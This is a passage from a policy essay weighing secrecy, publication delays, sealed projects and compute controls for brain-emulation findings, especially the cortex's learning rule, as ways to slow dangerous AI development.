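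Bostrom also thinks that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist, because societies invest too little in gathering and spreading knowledge, and ignorance is dangerous too. People who propose secrecy may also have their own motives. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that officials with access to secrets gain status from it and so tend to see publication as a threat. This is a good reason not to let the agency that would keep learning rules secret decide which ones to withhold.

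Another of his options is to invest less in discovering certain things. A government could fund wiring maps and studies of the brain's drives but not the search for the cortex's learning rule. This would require no secrecy, and grant agencies could enforce it by turning down proposals. But stroke researchers would lose money for work they need, while Flourish and Astera, which have their own funds, would carry on. The policy might then only ensure that a private company found the rule first.

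### Limits on what a laboratory releases

A laboratory could publish its recordings but withhold the learning rule it derived from them. Funders could make this a condition of their grants, and other neuroscientists would still receive the data they most lack. But other people could derive the rule from the same recordings, so this approach is safe only for data that contain little trace of the rule, such as a single wiring map or recordings from an animal that has already finished learning.

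Under tiered access, like the scheme proposed for pathogen data, an archive's managers would approve users and close the accounts of those who broke its terms. This would reduce the number of groups looking for the learning rule but would not slow the groups that have access. Closing an account would also not help once its user had worked out the rule, because the user could remember it.

Delaying publication works better than classification in the case where classification works worst. Suppose researchers with a paper on the rule that five groups are close to finding agree to wait six months before publishing. There is about a 40% chance that AI developers will get the rule within that time, so the delay gains about 0.4 years on average. If the researchers and the journal can arrange it quietly, with a one-off loss of 0.1 instead of 1, the net benefit is about +0.2, compared with −0.2 for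 classifying the same rule. Six months might also be long enough for governments to lower the compute cap and look for unregistered chips.

Journal editors and funders would have to enforce the delay, and neither can stop an author from posting a preprint. Authors would mostly worry about losing credit to a rival who published during the wait. Journals can partly solve this by recording when they received the paper. The *Physical Review* did so during the Second World War, and in 1946 it printed an early paper on plutonium with its 1941 submission date.

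### Voluntary silence

Laboratories could also agree among themselves not to publish. In MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), Nate Soares explained why the institute had adopted a similar policy for itself, called "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

Soares mainly argued that nobody can tell in advance what an insight will lead to. Interval arithmetic calculates with an upper and a lower bound for each number, so that rounding errors cannot mislead anyone. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing it would not have sped up AI. Probability theory cannot recognise a photograph of a cat by itself, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. MIRI wanted to understand how to build AI safely and could not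 know which kind of result it would find, so Soares concluded that it should release information late, possibly very late.

Neuroscientists could apply the comparison to their own work more easily than MIRI could. If Byrnes is right about how the brain divides its functions, a study of the hypothalamus is likely to resemble interval arithmetic, and a study of how the cortex corrects its errors would resemble probability theory.

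MIRI's researchers also reported that fear of what their ideas might lead to had made them avoid thinking about some subjects. They said they thought more freely in closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would leave without a long process. This is an argument for reviewing results after scientists have found them, rather than reviewing proposals. A plasticity researcher who expected officials to question every proposal might leave the emulation project for another topic.

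Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism from outsiders. He also acknowledged that longer delays would leave others less time to build on a result and make them more likely to waste effort discovering it independently. Two years later MIRI reported limited progress on the research the policy was meant to protect, and its leaders turned much of their attention elsewhere. Secrecy may not have been to blame, because the research was speculative from the start.

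The policy bound only one small institute, whose managers could enforce it through hiring and daily supervision. A whole field would need something closer to the flu researchers' moratorium, which scientists would have to enforce through disapproval. Benson-Tilsen thinks that treaties, academic norms and social stigma together could delay advanced AI significantly. He says people would still do conceptual research but would be afraid to share it. Byrnes considers this extremely unlikely. He says the most dangerous research is aimed at a new and more powerful kind of AI, and nearly everyone he can think of who is doing it already describes it as good for safety, most of them sincerely. If so, stigma would fall mainly on scientists who described their work candidly.

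### A sealed project

A government could put all work on human brain emulation inside one closed organisation, which would publish nothing until it had a working emulation. Security staff would enforce secrecy through clearances, contracts and prosecution. Supporters argue that this would prevent AI developers from using partial emulations.

Benson-Tilsen finds this plan implausible because the project would be too large and take too long. To succeed, its scientists would have to build the partial emulations he fears, and people who left for other jobs would take that knowledge with them. He thinks AI safety research has already had the opposite problem, in which researchers who keep their ideas to themselves are too isolated to solve something so hard.

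The chance of a leak grows with the number of people and the number of years. If 500 people work on the project for 20 years and one leak occurs in every 1,000 person-years, the chance of no leak is e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. If only 30 people learned the rule, and only in the last ten years, the chance of no leak would be e⁻⁰·³, or about 74%. But those 30 would have to find their mistakes without help from the other 470. The assumed leak rate is plausible, given how soon Fuchs and Hall leaked the bomb design.

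A secret project's success would make its findings harder to keep secret. Bostrom suggests that military research may leak faster the further a country is ahead of its rivals, so a country far ahead gains little by extending its lead. A sealed project with a ten-year lead would be a very attractive target for spies. When it announced an emulation, it would also reveal that the cortex's learning rule works on a computer.

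During a pause, a sealed project would also frighten other governments. Scher and colleagues write that every party to the agreement will want assurance that the others have no secret AI projects. A closed laboratory with thousands of chips and a brain model that learns looks just like one from the outside. The United States and China could run the project together or admit each other's inspectors, but then both governments would have the learning rule.

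### Controls on the people who would use it

All these measures are meant to lengthen T. Governments could instead reduce g by making it harder to use the rule to build a dangerous AI. In the MIRI draft, national agencies and an international body would do this by controlling chips. They would find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, inspections and informers, and track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing AI systems or training new ones.

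These controls work however developers got the rule, and they can make secrecy pointless. If they prevented 80% of the damage from a tenfold gain, g would fall from 1 to 0.2, the same as c in the table. Withholding the rule would then have no net yearly benefit, and the government would not recover the one-off cost even in the large-project case.

Controls on users are weakest against small clusters, which a better learning rule would make more useful, and against countries outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China paused, somebody else would reach the frontier in perhaps a couple of years. A published learning rule would shorten those times. Officials should therefore count in g only the damage that controls on users could not prevent.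 A rule that let a dozen unregistered chips train a dangerous model would count in full, while one that halved the cost of a very large training run would add little to g, because inspectors would still see the run.

### Matching the measures to the four outputs

An emulation laboratory produces wiring diagrams, fitted models, learning rules and tools, and they need different treatment.

| Output | How soon would outsiders have it anyway? | What would it add to AI? | Most suitable measure |
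| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single wiring diagram | Some are already public | Little | Publish it |
| Series of diagrams from animals at different stages of learning | Years, because few laboratories could afford them | Possibly the rule itself | Tiered access |
| Fitted model that cannot learn | A few years | Little | Publish it |
| Fitted model that learns | As soon as someone finds the rule | As much as the rule | Keep it on controlled computers |
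| Learning rule that several groups are close to | Months to a couple of years | Possibly a lot | Short delay, then publication and a lower cap |
| Learning rule that only a large project could reach | Perhaps a decade | Uncertain until someone tests it | Classification, if the gain is large and controls on users are weak |
| Tools | Soon, because laboratories share them | Nothing directly | Publish most of them |

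A developer could still enlarge and retrain a published model that cannot learn, but would be applying an ordinary learning rule to an unusual network. MICrONS gives little reason to expect much from that.

For a model that learns, the laboratory could run experiments sent in by outside scientists and report the model's behaviour without giving them the file. This would help a medical researcher who wanted to simulate recovery from a stroke. But a persistent AI developer may be able to work out the model's learning rule by watching how it changes after thousands of carefully chosen experiences. The laboratory would therefore have to limit the number of experiments and check the requests for suspicious patterns.

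Tools are harder to judge than the table suggests, because they can change T for other findings. A program that traces neurons ten times faster speeds up mapping but barely affects the search for a learning rule. A microscope that follows ten times as many synapses in a living animal could bring several more groups close to the rule, so a secret expected to last a decade might last only a year or two. Before allowing publication of such a tool, officials would need to consider which secrets they were still trying to keep. They would struggle to withhold it for long, though, because researchers studying memory loss and epilepsy would want it too.
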